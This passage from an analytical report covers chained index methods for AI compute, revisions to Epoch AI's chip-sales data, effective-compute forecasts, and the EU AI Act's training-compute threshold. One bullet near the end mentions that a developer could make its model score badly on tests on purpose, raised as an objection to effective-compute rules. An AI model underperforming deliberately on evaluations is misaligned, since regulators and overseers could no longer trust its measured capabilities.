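They also expect the price of AI to fall more slowly if AI becomes able to replace workers across much of the economy, because buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models. A slower fall would narrow the gap between the two halves of the index. If the price of inference fell 72% a year instead of 94%, and nothing else changed, inference and training would both grow 8.8×, and every formula and set of shares would give the same result.

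## Choosing a base year and chaining the years

An index that runs for several years needs a rule for updating its weights. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for a single year give growth of 23.9× at old prices and 14.4× at new ones. The choice of prices matters more over a longer period, because prices from one end of the series become less representative of the other.

### The same quantities, three growth rates

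In an invented example, a country's AI companies sell two services, chat and agent work. In year 1 they sell 100 units of chat and 10 of agent work, and a unit of agent work costs five times as much as a unit of chat. In year 2 they sell 200 units of chat and 100 of agent work, and a unit of each costs the same.

| Weights (chat, agent work) | Year 1 total | Year 2 total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
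| Year 1 prices (1, 5) | 150 | 700 | 4.67× |
| Year 2 prices (1, 1) | 110 | 300 | 2.73× |
| Fisher index | | | 3.57× |

Changing the weight year from year 1 to year 2 cuts measured growth from 4.67× to 2.73×, whereas changing the reference year would only rescale the series. Statistical offices have often changed both at once and called it "rebasing", so readers can easily mistake a change of weights for a simple rescaling.

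### Computers in the US national accounts

For decades the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measured real output by valuing every year's production at the prices of a single year. The method was simple, and the choice of year made little difference as long as relative prices changed slowly.

BEA's *Alternative Measures of Real GNP* (1989) gives two reasons why that had changed. Energy and food prices had swung widely in the 1970s, and in 1985 BEA introduced a quality-adjusted price index for computers, which showed prices falling about 15% a year between 1982 and 1988. BEA calculated that growth in gross national product, a close relative of GDP, was about 0.3 percentage points a year lower over those six years with 1987 prices than with 1982 prices. Computers had the fastest-growing output and the fastest-falling prices, so later prices gave them much less weight.

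A difference of 0.3 points is large for a national economy. Charles Steindel of the New York Fed compared it with estimates that the fall in US saving during the 1980s, including the growth of the budget deficit, had lowered growth by about 0.5 points a year. In his extreme example of what goes wrong, a factory makes widgets, which were cheaper than computers in 1987 but cost the same by 1995. If the factory switches to computers in 1995, its output at 1987 prices jumps, although buyers value the computers no more than the widgets.

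The further the weight year is from the period in question, the worse the distortion. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US growth in 1998 with four sets of prices:

- 4.5% with 1995 prices;
- 6.5% with 1990 prices;
- 18.8% with 1980 prices;
- 37.4% with 1970 prices.

BEA had dealt with this by moving the weight year forward about every five years. That made the latest figures more accurate but the older ones less so, since growth before the weight year tends to come out too low. Each move also revised the whole history of US growth. According to Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, the old method understated past expansions and overstated the one under way in the 1990s, so comparisons between them may have been biased in favor of the 1990s expansion by roughly one percentage point.

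The errors in the older figures were just as large. When BEA changed its method, its estimate of growth between 1929 and 1958 rose from 2.8% to 3.4% a year, largely for this reason, according to BEA. Over those 29 years, the economy grew 2.6× by the new estimate, compared with 2.2× by the old one. For manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* gives growth of 1.7% a year with 1987 prices and 2.7% with the new method.

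Some observers disliked the change because it lowered measured growth in recent years, when they expected computers to be speeding up the economy. Steindel replied that moving the weight year from 1987 to 1992 would also have lowered it, and that wanting a higher number was a poor reason to keep 1987 prices. New weights for an AI index are likely to draw the same complaint.

### Linking each year to the next

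In 1996 BEA switched to a chained Fisher index. A chained index measures growth only between neighbouring years and multiplies the results:

index in year t = index in year t−1 × Fisher growth from t−1 to t

Each Fisher link uses prices from the two years it joins. The growth rate for 1990, for example, depends on 1989 and 1990 prices, so later price changes don't affect it, though new data about those two years can still change it.

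*Chain-weighting* (Steindel, 1995) illustrates the difference with an economy that makes only potato chips and computers. Between 1977 and 1992, potato chip production rises 30%, from 10,000 bags to 13,000, and the price rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Computer production doubles every five years, from one to eight, while the price halves every five years, from $10,000 to $1,250.

| Prices used | Total growth, 1977–92 |
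|---|---|
| 1977 | 253% |
| 1982 | 142% |
| 1987 | 82% |
| 1992 | 53% |
| Chained, in five-year steps | 108% |

When prices and quantities move steadily in one direction, chaining also makes the choice of formula less important. In the chat and agent example, we can add a year halfway between the two, with quantities of 141 and 31.6 and prices of 1 and 2.24, so that each quantity and price changes by the same factor in both halves. Chaining the halves gives 3.99× with old prices and 3.01× with new ones, compared with 4.67× and 2.73× without chaining. The chained Fisher index is 3.46×.

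Korinek and McKelvey's 2024 growth figures show the same thing. If training and inference each grew steadily through the year and stayed at half of spending, two half-year links would give 21.2× with old prices and 16.2× with new ones, compared with 23.9× and 14.4× for a single full-year link. The Fisher index is 18.5× with any number of links, which is a good reason to use it in a field that changes so much in a year.

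The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international standard for national accounts, recommends chaining once a year. Technical progress and rising incomes rarely reverse, so relative prices tend to keep moving in the same direction from year to year. Chaining also helps with new products, because a product is more likely to be on sale in two neighbouring years than in two years further apart. This matters for AI, where few companies in 2026 would still pay for a model from 2023.

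### Parts that don't add up to the total

With fixed weights, the parts of an index sum exactly to the total. According to the United Nations chapter, even one link in a chain is enough to break this property.

In the example of chat and agent work, spending in year 1 was 150, so growth of 3.57× puts the year 2 total at 535 in year 1 dollars. But chat is 200 and agent work is 500 when each is valued at year 1 prices, which adds up to 700. Dividing 500 by 535 would give agent work a 93% share of the total, while at year 2 prices it is a third of spending.

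Economists make this mistake with real data. Whelan describes a calculation that subtracts computer output from US real GDP and gives growth of 2.1% a year for the rest of the economy between 1996 and 1998, compared with 3.8% for the whole. The subtraction removes too much, because base-year prices greatly overstate computers' contribution to the chained total. The correct way to exclude computers is to rebuild the index without them.

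The errors grow with distance from the reference year. Landefeld and Parker calculated how much each part of the economy contributed to growth in the expansion of 1954 to 1957. In chained 1992 dollars, business equipment accounted for 6.2% of growth, and the main components left 8.4% of growth unexplained. With late 1955 as the reference period, equipment accounted for 10.1%, and almost no growth was left unexplained.

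In *Chained-dollar estimates*, BEA currently advises using chained figures for growth rates but not for a component's share of the total or its contribution to growth. The same should apply to an AI index. A statement such as "inference makes up 80% of AI output in 2023 dollars" is not meaningful in a chained series. An analyst who wants the share should calculate it from current spending.

### Drift

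A chained index can also end up in the wrong place when weights swing back and forth. Suppose that chat always sells 100 units at $1, while the price of agent work falls and recovers:

- Year 1: agent work costs $1, and customers buy 100 units.
- Year 2: the price drops to $0.50, and they buy 300.
- Year 3: the price returns to $1. Some customers are slow to cut back, so they buy 150.
- Year 4: the price is still $1, and they buy 100.

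Year 4 is identical to year 1, so an index that compares the two directly gives exactly 1, whatever the weights. The three Fisher links are 1.83, 0.66 and 0.80, and their product is 0.966, so the chained index shows a false fall of 3.4%. After five such cycles it would stand at 0.84. A chain of links that use only the old prices would instead rise to 1.12 after one cycle.

A fixed-weight index can't drift this way, because its growth always lies between the growth rates of its parts. In the example, both parts have a growth factor of 1, but the chained index's growth factor is not 1. The drift comes from customers' delayed response. If they had gone straight back to 100 units in year 3, the two Fisher links would have cancelled exactly.

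Drift is often small in a broad index with annual or slowly changing weights. Cage et al., in *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, estimated that drift adds 0.11% to price change in the main US chained index. They found much more drift in an index that linked every month using only old weights. The UN chapter advises against chaining when prices and quantities keep reversing, and warns particularly about seasonal data. Epoch AI publishes chip sales by quarter, but an index built on these data should probably update its weights once a year, especially if it uses rents, which can change quickly.

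Chained price indices for high-tech goods can drift even without such swings. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024), in *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, studied monthly sales of six kinds of electronic goods from 2011 to 2020. They compared a chained price index with one that estimates a fixed quality level for each model using data from all the years.

| Product | Chained index, yearly price change | Benchmark, yearly price change |
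|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −26.9% | −17.5% |
| Notebook computers | −15.7% | −7.6% |
| Desktop computers | −11.6% | −5.7% |
| Tablets | −16.7% | −13.8% |

A price index that falls too fast makes output appear to grow too fast. Over the ten years, the gap for televisions would make output look more than three times as large as it was. Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler trace the problem to the way each model starts out expensive and gains market share, then gets cheaper and loses it. They also argue that chaining mixes quality improvements into price changes, because each link holds quality constant at a different level.

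A direct comparison over ten years isn't possible for most of these goods. The average desktop model stayed on the market for 24 months, and nearly all the models on sale in the first month had gone by the end. AI chips go through the same cycle more slowly, so their price indices may drift in a similar way. AI services are harder to judge, because Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler say their findings may not apply to IT services, which improve quickly but don't show the same pattern of prices and market shares.

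### Effective compute in one year's algorithms

Forecasters of AI progress mostly use something close to a fixed-weight index. They express effective compute in terms of one year's algorithms, much as BEA once expressed output in 1982 prices.

A 2023 model from Epoch AI estimates when developers will be able to train an AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution. It first estimates how many FLOP the training would take with 2023 algorithms. For each future year, it then multiplies projections of spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress since 2023. The forecast date is the first year in which the product exceeds that FLOP requirement. With its default settings, the model gave a 57% chance that such training would be possible by 2030, although Epoch AI said this figure was not its overall view.

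Epoch AI took the rate of algorithmic progress from research on computer vision and adjusted it with a factor based on an internal poll. It also capped the total gain, at about 160,000× in a typical simulation. The rate in that simulation is about 2.3× a year, so the cap would hardly affect the forecast for the first ten years.

Later work uses the same kind of product. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth of about 1.5× a year from better hardware and 2.5× from investment with algorithmic gains to reach what it calls a conservative 10× a year for effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) multiplies training compute by an algorithmic factor and assumes that the length of tasks an AI can complete is a fixed function of the result. In its model, algorithms improve faster when developers spend more compute on experiments, so a slowdown in compute also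 slows algorithmic progress.

These models need a fixed reference because they compare effective compute with a fixed target. But the multiplier depends on the reference algorithm, as Gundlach and colleagues found. If no amount of compute would let an old algorithm match a new one, the multiplier is infinite. Using an old reference algorithm is like valuing 1998 computers at 1970 prices.

Measuring each year's algorithms against the previous year's would avoid this. Many forecasts effectively do so already when they compound a recent yearly gain, such as 3×, over several years. They then treat the result as if it were in 2023 FLOP, which is valid only if the yearly gains multiply.

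### Apples, oranges and pears

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute and forecasting, argues that gains from different years mostly don't multiply together. He imagines a farm whose apple harvest grows tenfold in 2022, its orange harvest tenfold in 2023 and its pear harvest tenfold in 2024, and points out that the farm isn't growing 1,000 times as much fruit.

Nesov accepts that gains in compute per dollar multiply over many years, because cheaper compute helps with whatever developers do next. But he argues that most algorithmic gains apply only to the models and tasks of their time. Better filtering of training data may stop helping once runs grow large enough to need more text. A method that raises scores on one benchmark adds little after developers switch to others.

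A properly weighted index gives a sensible answer for the fruit. If the farm starts with 10 tonnes of each fruit, all at the same price, total output goes from 30 tonnes to 120, then 210, then 300, and the yearly growth factors of 4, 1.75 and 1.43 multiply to 10. The figure of 1,000 appears only if each year's link covers just the fruit whose output rose that year, which gives that fruit a weight of 100%.

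Some of the error returns when prices change. If each fruit's price falls to a tenth as its harvest grows tenfold, spending on each fruit stays the same, and the Fisher link is 2.39 every year. The chained index reaches 13.7, although every harvest has grown exactly 10×. Links that use only old prices would give 4 every year and 64 in total. Chaining with the Fisher formula therefore removes nearly all of the error in Nesov's example, as long as every link includes all the fruit.

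Measurements of algorithmic progress rarely cover all tasks and run sizes, because researchers normally test a new method on those that matter at the time. The next table gives an invented example in which a company adopts a new data filter and trains at a larger scale every year. Each figure is the compute multiplier relative to unfiltered data.

| | Small run | Medium run | Large run |
|---|---|---|---|
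| 2023 filter | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 filter | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 filter | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The company does a small run in 2023, a medium one in 2024 and a large one in 2025. Each year's new filter is three times as efficient as the previous one at that year's run size, so the chained multiplier is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. But the 2025 run is only three times as efficient as it would have been with unfiltered data, because the chain includes the gain from each new filter but not the loss of that gain when the runs become too large for the filter. Comparing the filters at both the old and the new run size and taking the geometric mean, as in a Fisher index, lowers the total from 27 to 9, which is still three times too high.

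Chaining can also make the total too low. In the earlier example of two algorithms with different slopes, the new one had a multiplier of 2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁷. A company that adopts it at 10²⁵ FLOP records a multiplier of 2.5. If the company then moves up to 10²⁷ FLOP, the next link is 1 because the algorithm hasn't changed, and the chained multiplier stays at 2.5 instead of rising to 4. An analyst measuring new ideas may want the 2.5, but it understates how many FLOP the old algorithm would have needed.

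Which error is larger depends on how many gains last. Several important gains seem to last, including those from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Some direct comparisons in the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues show gains of about 4× a year over periods longer than a year.

On the other side, Nesov cites a direct comparison of the original transformer with an improved version from six years later, trained on the same data. He reads it as showing a multiplier of about 5, or 1.3× a year. A rate of 3× a year would give 729× over the same period. The comparison understates the gain because it leaves out better data and mixture-of-experts models, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of nearly 150. Patel and Han's figure of about 15× over six years includes better data. Both comparisons used small runs, so neither is enough to establish the rate for the largest models.

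The difference can change a forecast by years. Suppose that a capability needs 100 million times as much effective compute as today's largest run, and that training compute grows 5× a year. With algorithmic gains of 3× a year, developers get there in 6.8 years, but if only 1.3× a year carries over, they need 9.8 years. If compute growth slows to 2× a year, the gap widens to 10.3 versus 19.3 years, because the forecast relies more on algorithms.

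An overstated multiplier could cause larger errors in forecasts with feedback. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI systems speed up the research that improves them, so with an overstated multiplier the model would predict that they start to help too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the model's results depend mainly on the speed and extent of that automation, and that nobody has systematically replicated the model. The review also notes that progress has been faster than early forecasts of this type assumed, so an overstated multiplier hasn't necessarily made them too optimistic overall.

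The best check on a chained multiplier is to compare it with a direct one wherever both exist. A developer could retrain a three-year-old recipe at close to today's scale, with settings tuned for that scale, and see whether today's recipe beats it by the product of the three yearly gains. This would be expensive at full size, but runs a tenth or a hundredth as large would show whether any mismatch grows or shrinks with scale. If the direct multiplier is much lower, the chained one shouldn't be used in a forecast with a fixed target.

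### Matching the method to the comparison

An annually chained Fisher index is usually the best way to measure growth in chips, training and inference over many years, because the mix changes steadily and nearly always towards newer products. Shares should be calculated from current spending, not from the index. Effective compute needs more caution. A chained multiplier measures reasonably well how fast new methods are arriving, but a long-run total is credible only as far back as direct comparisons support it.

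Comparing two neighbouring years does not require a chain. A single Fisher comparison uses the weights of both years, and publishing the results with old and new weights next to it lets readers see how much the answer depends on the weights. BEA advised in 1989 that a comparison of two years should use weights representative of one or both. A series with 2018 weights would be a poor guide to what changed between 2025 and 2026.

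Weights can differ between countries in the same year, just as they do between years. Suppose country A has 300 new chips and 100 old ones, and country B has 50 new and 200 old. A new chip rents for four times as much as an old one in A, and eight times as much in B, where export controls make new chips scarce.

- At A's rents, A has 1,300 units and B has 400, a ratio of 3.25.
- At B's rents, A has 2,500 units and B has 600, a ratio of 4.17.
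- The Fisher ratio is 3.68.

Each country looks relatively smaller at its own prices, because it has more of what is cheap there. The Fisher ratio treats the two countries alike. Chaining through a third country would generally give a different answer, which would depend on the country chosen, because countries have no natural order as years do. For a narrower question, such as which country could pre-train a larger model, a technical weight like H100e is better than either country's rents.

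## Revising a published index

A chained index gets new weights every year by design. Its past figures can also change, because its publishers learn more about the quantities, find a better way to estimate them, or decide that the weights were wrong. These causes affect the index differently, and a reader who sees only the new total can't tell which one caused the change.

### New data, new methods, new weights

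In January 2026, Epoch AI released estimates of AI chip sales that put the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). It revised the data twice within three months, according to the accompanying changelog (Epoch AI, 2026).

In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to about 1.4 million. It had based the earlier figure on what it knew about Project Rainier, a large Amazon deployment, and based the new one on sales volumes that Amazon had disclosed. At a weight of 0.67 H100e per chip, the change removed roughly 740,000 H100e, or about 5% of the January world total.

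Some of the January changes were to the method. Epoch AI began to treat price errors in its models of AMD's and Google's chips as multiples rather than fixed amounts, which made little difference. It also fixed a bug in the Nvidia model, which had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended and so underestimated the number of chips. The corrected model estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia said it had sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly. This almost cancelled the effect of the fix on the total, so comparing the old and new totals would not reveal either change.

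The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026 alongside H100e, uses new weights. For the same chips, it gives a year's growth of 4.6× instead of 2.6×. Five days earlier, Epoch AI had reported that Broadcom's quarterly TPU shipments had doubled to 2 million H100e.

### Why the mix matters more than the count

Epoch AI's most important January revision was to its estimates for Google's TPUs. It raised their estimated computing capacity by 36%, but their number by only 5.28% and their total cost by only 2.73%. After feedback from experts, Epoch AI had concluded that Google switches to new generations faster than previously assumed. In the revised estimates, the v6e starts a little later than before but makes up most shipments by early 2025, and the v7 begins to replace it in the third quarter of 2025.

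A weighted total is the number of chips multiplied by their average weight. If the number rose by a factor of 1.053 and the total by 1.36, the average weight rose by a factor of 1.29. The changelog lists no change to the weight of any type of chip. The average rose because Epoch AI now thinks that newer types made up a larger share of the chips.

For example, if each v6e TPU counts as 0.93 of an H100 and each v7 as 2.3, a million of these TPUs add up to 1.20 million H100e when 20% are v7s. When 40% are v7s, they add up to 1.48 million, which is 23% more.

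Estimated spending limits how far a revision can move the TPU count. Epoch AI estimates how much Google spends on TPUs, mainly from the revenue of its supplier Broadcom, and divides by an average price. In January it lowered its range for Broadcom's recent profit margin from 50–70% to 50–65%. At the midpoints, that makes each chip 6% cheaper, so the same spending buys 6% more chips. A shift toward newer generations, which cost more, lowers the count. The mix of generations has no similar constraint, because Google doesn't disclose its TPU volumes.

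Nvidia's chips show the same effect on a smaller scale. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so his figure meant 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two totals differ by only 2%, but a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the totals in H100e are 11.5 million and 10.7 million, a difference of 8%. Epoch AI decided that its figures were close enough and left the gap unresolved. Reading Huang's 6 million as whole chips would have made the gap much larger.

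The next table splits three revisions into factors that multiply to give the result. The first two revisions change a total, and the third changes a year's growth.

| Revision | Number of chips | Mix of types | Weight of each type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs, January 2026 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1 | 1.36 |
| Trainium2, March 2026 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| World growth, November 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

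The first two revisions probably had little effect on the world total. If TPUs made up a fifth of it in January, one revision added about 7% and the other subtracted about 5%. But the ratio of Google's TPUs to Amazon's Trainium2s, measured in H100e, rose 2.4-fold in under two months. Revisions therefore affect comparisons between companies much more than they affect the total.

### Replacing the H100

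According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, and the B300 brought in most of it. Epoch AI chose the H100 as its unit because the chip was popular, and that reason is getting weaker.

How a new unit affects the index depends on whether anything else changes with it. Suppose a company has a million H100s and buys a million GB300s the next year.

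| Unit and measure | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit speed | 1 million | 3.5 million | 3.5× |
| GB300, 8-bit speed | 0.4 million | 1.4 million | 3.5× |
| GB300, speed in the fastest format down to 4 bits | 0.13 million | 1.13 million | 8.5× |
| GB300, Inference Performance Index | 0.04 million | 1.04 million | 26× |

The second row divides every figure in the first by 2.5, just as changing the reference year would. The third row also changes the number format. Only the GB300 has a 4-bit mode, so it goes from 2.5 H100s to 7.5, and then to 25 in the fourth row.

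A publisher updating its unit could easily make the third change while meaning to make only the second, because buyers of a GB300 pay partly for its 4-bit speed. The company's growth would be 4.4× with the earlier estimate of 1.34 for FP4 training instead of 3.

The H100's falling sales aren't a strong reason to replace it as the unit. A unit needs a fixed and well-known specification, and the H100 will still have one after sales end. Keeping it also means that figures from 2024 and 2028 will be in the same unit. A change would be worthwhile if 8-bit speed stopped being a sensible measure, for instance because most training had moved to 4 bits. The new unit should then have a new name.

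### SPEC's reference machines

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit founded in 1988, has dealt with this problem for decades. It publishes sets of test programs for ordinary computer processors. A machine's score on each program is the time a reference machine took divided by the time the tested machine took. In one of SPEC's examples, a program that plays Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 seconds on the tested machine, so the tested machine scored 12.7.

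SPEC uses old reference machines on purpose, or at least doesn't mind their age. The reference machine for its 2017 suite is a Sun Fire V490 with hardware from 2007, which scores exactly 1.00 on its result page (SPEC, 2017). For the 2026 suite, SPEC chose a Lenovo server with a processor from 2019.

SPEC points out that the choice of reference machine doesn't affect how any two machines compare, because it averages the scores with a geometric mean. For example, if machine A runs two programs in 2 and 8 seconds and machine B runs both in 4, they get equal scores whichever one is the reference. With an arithmetic mean, whichever machine wasn't the reference would score 25% higher.

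- If the reference machine takes 4 and 8 seconds, A scores 2 and 1, and B scores 1 and 2. They tie on either kind of average.
- If the reference machine takes 8 seconds on both, A scores 4 and 1, and B scores 2 and 2. The geometric means still tie at 2, but the ordinary averages are 2.5 and 2, which puts A ahead.

When an index weights chips by an ordinary average of their speed and memory ratios to a reference chip, replacing that reference chip can change the relative weights of all the others. This can't happen in an index that weights chips by one number, such as 8-bit speed.

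SPEC also changed the content in 2026, which does affect comparisons. SPEC (2026) announced 52 test programs, up from 43, and gave the ones it kept new workloads or newer code. It says that no formula converts 2017 scores into 2026 scores. Machines that did well on the old suite often do well on the new one, but the correlation is far from perfect. The new suite has a faster reference machine, so its scores are normally lower. A buyer who compared a 2017 score with a 2026 one could therefore think that a new computer was slower than an old one. *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a personal website, offers unofficial conversions for suites going back to 1989.

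### Linking an old series to a new one

Statistical offices use three main tools to keep a revised series usable. The first is a schedule. BEA normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP in successive months, followed by an annual update and, about every five years, a larger overhaul. Users know when figures will change, and BEA can hold changes in method for the overhaul.

Epoch AI revises its chip data whenever it gets new information, which is reasonable for a small organisation. Waiting until an annual update to remove 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that probably didn't exist would have been worse. An index could apply data corrections immediately but change its weights only on a fixed date, so that a mid-year jump could never come from new weights.

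The second tool is an overlap, in which the office publishes the old and new series for the same period, then scales one to match the other in that period. The table uses Epoch AI's growth figures of 2.6× and 4.6× for 2026, and its other figures are invented.

| Year | Old weights | New weights | Linked in 2025 | Linked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | 300 | 20 | 300 | 300 |
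| 2026 | 780 | 92 | 1,380 | 780 |
| 2027 | | 230 | 3,450 | 1,950 |

The new series is multiplied by 15 (300 ÷ 20) if the link is made in 2025, or by about 8.5 (780 ÷ 92) if it is made in 2026. Growth from 2024 to 2027 is 34.5× with the 2025 link and 19.5× with the 2026 link, because the link year determines which weights apply to 2026. If neither set of weights is clearly better for that year, one can use the geometric mean of the two growth rates, 3.46×, as a Fisher index does with old and new prices. Publishing both series for the overlap lets readers see how much the choice of link year matters.

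SPEC's timetable is similar. Starting three months after SPEC announced its 2026 suite, anyone who submitted a 2017 result to its website also had to submit a 2026 result. SPEC was due to stop accepting 2017 results after six months, in November 2026. Anyone publishing 2017 results elsewhere must disclose that SPEC has retired the 2017 suite.

An overlap period can link an index's old and new totals, but it doesn't give a general conversion factor. A million H100s and a million H200s both count as 1 million H100e, but on the Inference Performance Index they convert to 40,000 and 125,000 GB300s, respectively. Converting an old total correctly requires reweighting the number of chips of each type. Epoch AI publishes those numbers by quarter, so its series is much easier to revise than one that gives only the total.

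The third tool is an archive. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis stores past versions of US economic series, so researchers can look up the GDP estimate that was available on a given day. Without an archive, it is easy to mix versions. A chart that took its January figure for Trainium2 from the January data and its April figure from the April data would wrongly show Amazon losing 44% of its chips.

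### Forecasts on an earlier version

An error in the level of a series shifts a forecast by a fixed amount of time. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's findings from just before the TPU revision, puts growth at 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. At that rate, starting Amazon's stock of Trainium2s at 1.4 million instead of 2.5 million would delay every later milestone by about six months.

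An error in the growth rate compounds. Starting from 15 million H100e, three years of 3.3× annual growth gives 540 million, while 3.0× gives 405 million, a quarter less. A revision that affects only recent quarters, such as one that reflects a faster switch to new chips, changes the growth rate as well as the level.

New weights can make it unclear whether a forecast was right. A forecast of 3.3× growth between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 was too high as measured by H100e, which grew 2.6×, and too low as measured by the Inference Performance Index, which grew 4.6×. A forecaster who didn't name a measure could later describe the same forecast as either cautious or bold.

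Revisions also affect other series. Epoch AI converts reports of OpenAI's electricity capacity into computing power by assuming that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year. A change to the estimated Nvidia mix would therefore change the estimate for OpenAI, even without new information about OpenAI. Korinek and McKelvey's US production index also uses an assumed mix to convert electricity into chips.

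A forecast should therefore state the series, the unit, the version and what happens if the series changes. For example, a forecast could read, "Amazon will have bought at least 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2027, according to the 23 March 2026 version of Epoch AI's chip sales data, including later corrections to the data but not changes of definition." A forecast in H100e should also state that the weights are peak 8-bit speeds relative to the H100.

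Letting corrections count is the better rule for anyone who wants to know what happened. Organizers of a forecasting contest might prefer the first figure published after the deadline because it settles the question sooner, though it would sometimes reward a wrong answer. The forecaster should also save a copy of the data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) suggests a citation with a space for the date of access. Only that date could identify a version, because the citation is otherwise dated January 2025, a year before the release.

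### A legal threshold without weights

Some laws count operations without weights. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it counts each operation once regardless of number format or how good the algorithm is. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, address any risks to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

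The threshold has quickly become outdated. As of July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) listed one model in the EU, Inflection-2, with an officially reported total above the threshold, and a handful of others that probably exceeded it. GPT-6 Astra's estimated total is nearly 100 times the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel expects hundreds to pass it in the next few years, according to UDN's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

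*Article 51* of the Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without reopening the whole of it.

Heim and Koessler call the reference to hardware ambiguous and suspect it reflects a misunderstanding. Better chips make 10²⁵ operations cheaper, so more developers can afford to train a model with that many operations, but the model is no more capable than before. Cheaper chips could justify raising the threshold only if regulators had too many developers to supervise.

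Better algorithms increase what 10²⁵ operations can achieve. This is a reason to lower the threshold, so that it stays at the same level of capability, but also a reason to raise it, to avoid covering the growing number of small companies and academics who can now reach that level. Heim and Koessler also think the threshold should rise if society gets better at handling a given capability, or if regulators learn that models they had worried about are safe.

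The Commission does not seem to have used the clause by late 2026. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts that the Commission's research centre released in October 2025, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that a review was on the Commission's internal list of priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

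According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law amending the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, and its best-known change was to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The National Law Review notes that the obligations for the largest general-purpose models continued as planned. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models, so where the threshold is set now matters more.

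The Act sets no weights, but they can still enter the count through the choice of a chip's peak speed. Erben and colleagues recommend estimating training compute from the hardware, which requires that choice. If a chip does training and other work at once in different formats, they suggest using the peak speed of the shortest format as a precaution. On a B300 that runs 8-bit training alongside 4-bit inference, this would triple the count, so a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear to exceed the threshold. The Act also refers only to floating-point operations, so integer arithmetic may not count. Heim and Koessler recommend writing "operations" instead, and a former US executive order covered both kinds.

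### Effective compute in the law

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that new model designs and training techniques soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and that regulators should be able to revise theirs quickly. A threshold in effective compute would adjust to better algorithms without an amendment, because a developer with better methods would reach it with fewer operations.

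It is hard to know how much less compute newer methods need. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the compute multiplier has grown 3× a year since then, a model trained with the methods of December 2026 would need 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using the methods of December 2023. At 2× a year it would need 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 10× it would need 10²². All three rates are within the range of published estimates, but the highest and lowest thresholds they imply differ by a factor of 125. A company that had to prove which side of the threshold its model was on could hire an expert to defend almost any figure in that range.

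Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation, for several other reasons:

- It needs a measure of performance, and researchers don't agree on which one. Loss is easy to measure but says little about risk. Test scores say more, but a developer could make its model do badly on purpose.
- A developer knows its operation count before training starts but can measure performance only afterwards.
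- Checking the figure would require details of the algorithms, which companies keep secret from their competitors.

They think it is more useful inside companies, which have the data to calculate it and can use it to decide when a model needs another round of safety tests. They also imagine that a standard basket of benchmarks could one day make it something like GDP per capita for AI, but the changes in capability indices between versions suggest that this is a long way off.

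The threshold's purpose also matters. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the threshold should rise as the leading models improve. Erben and colleagues agree, and would aim to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For that purpose, regulators only need to rank recent models, and a plain count does this well enough. It could miss a very efficient developer, but the Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, and lets the developer of a model above it argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

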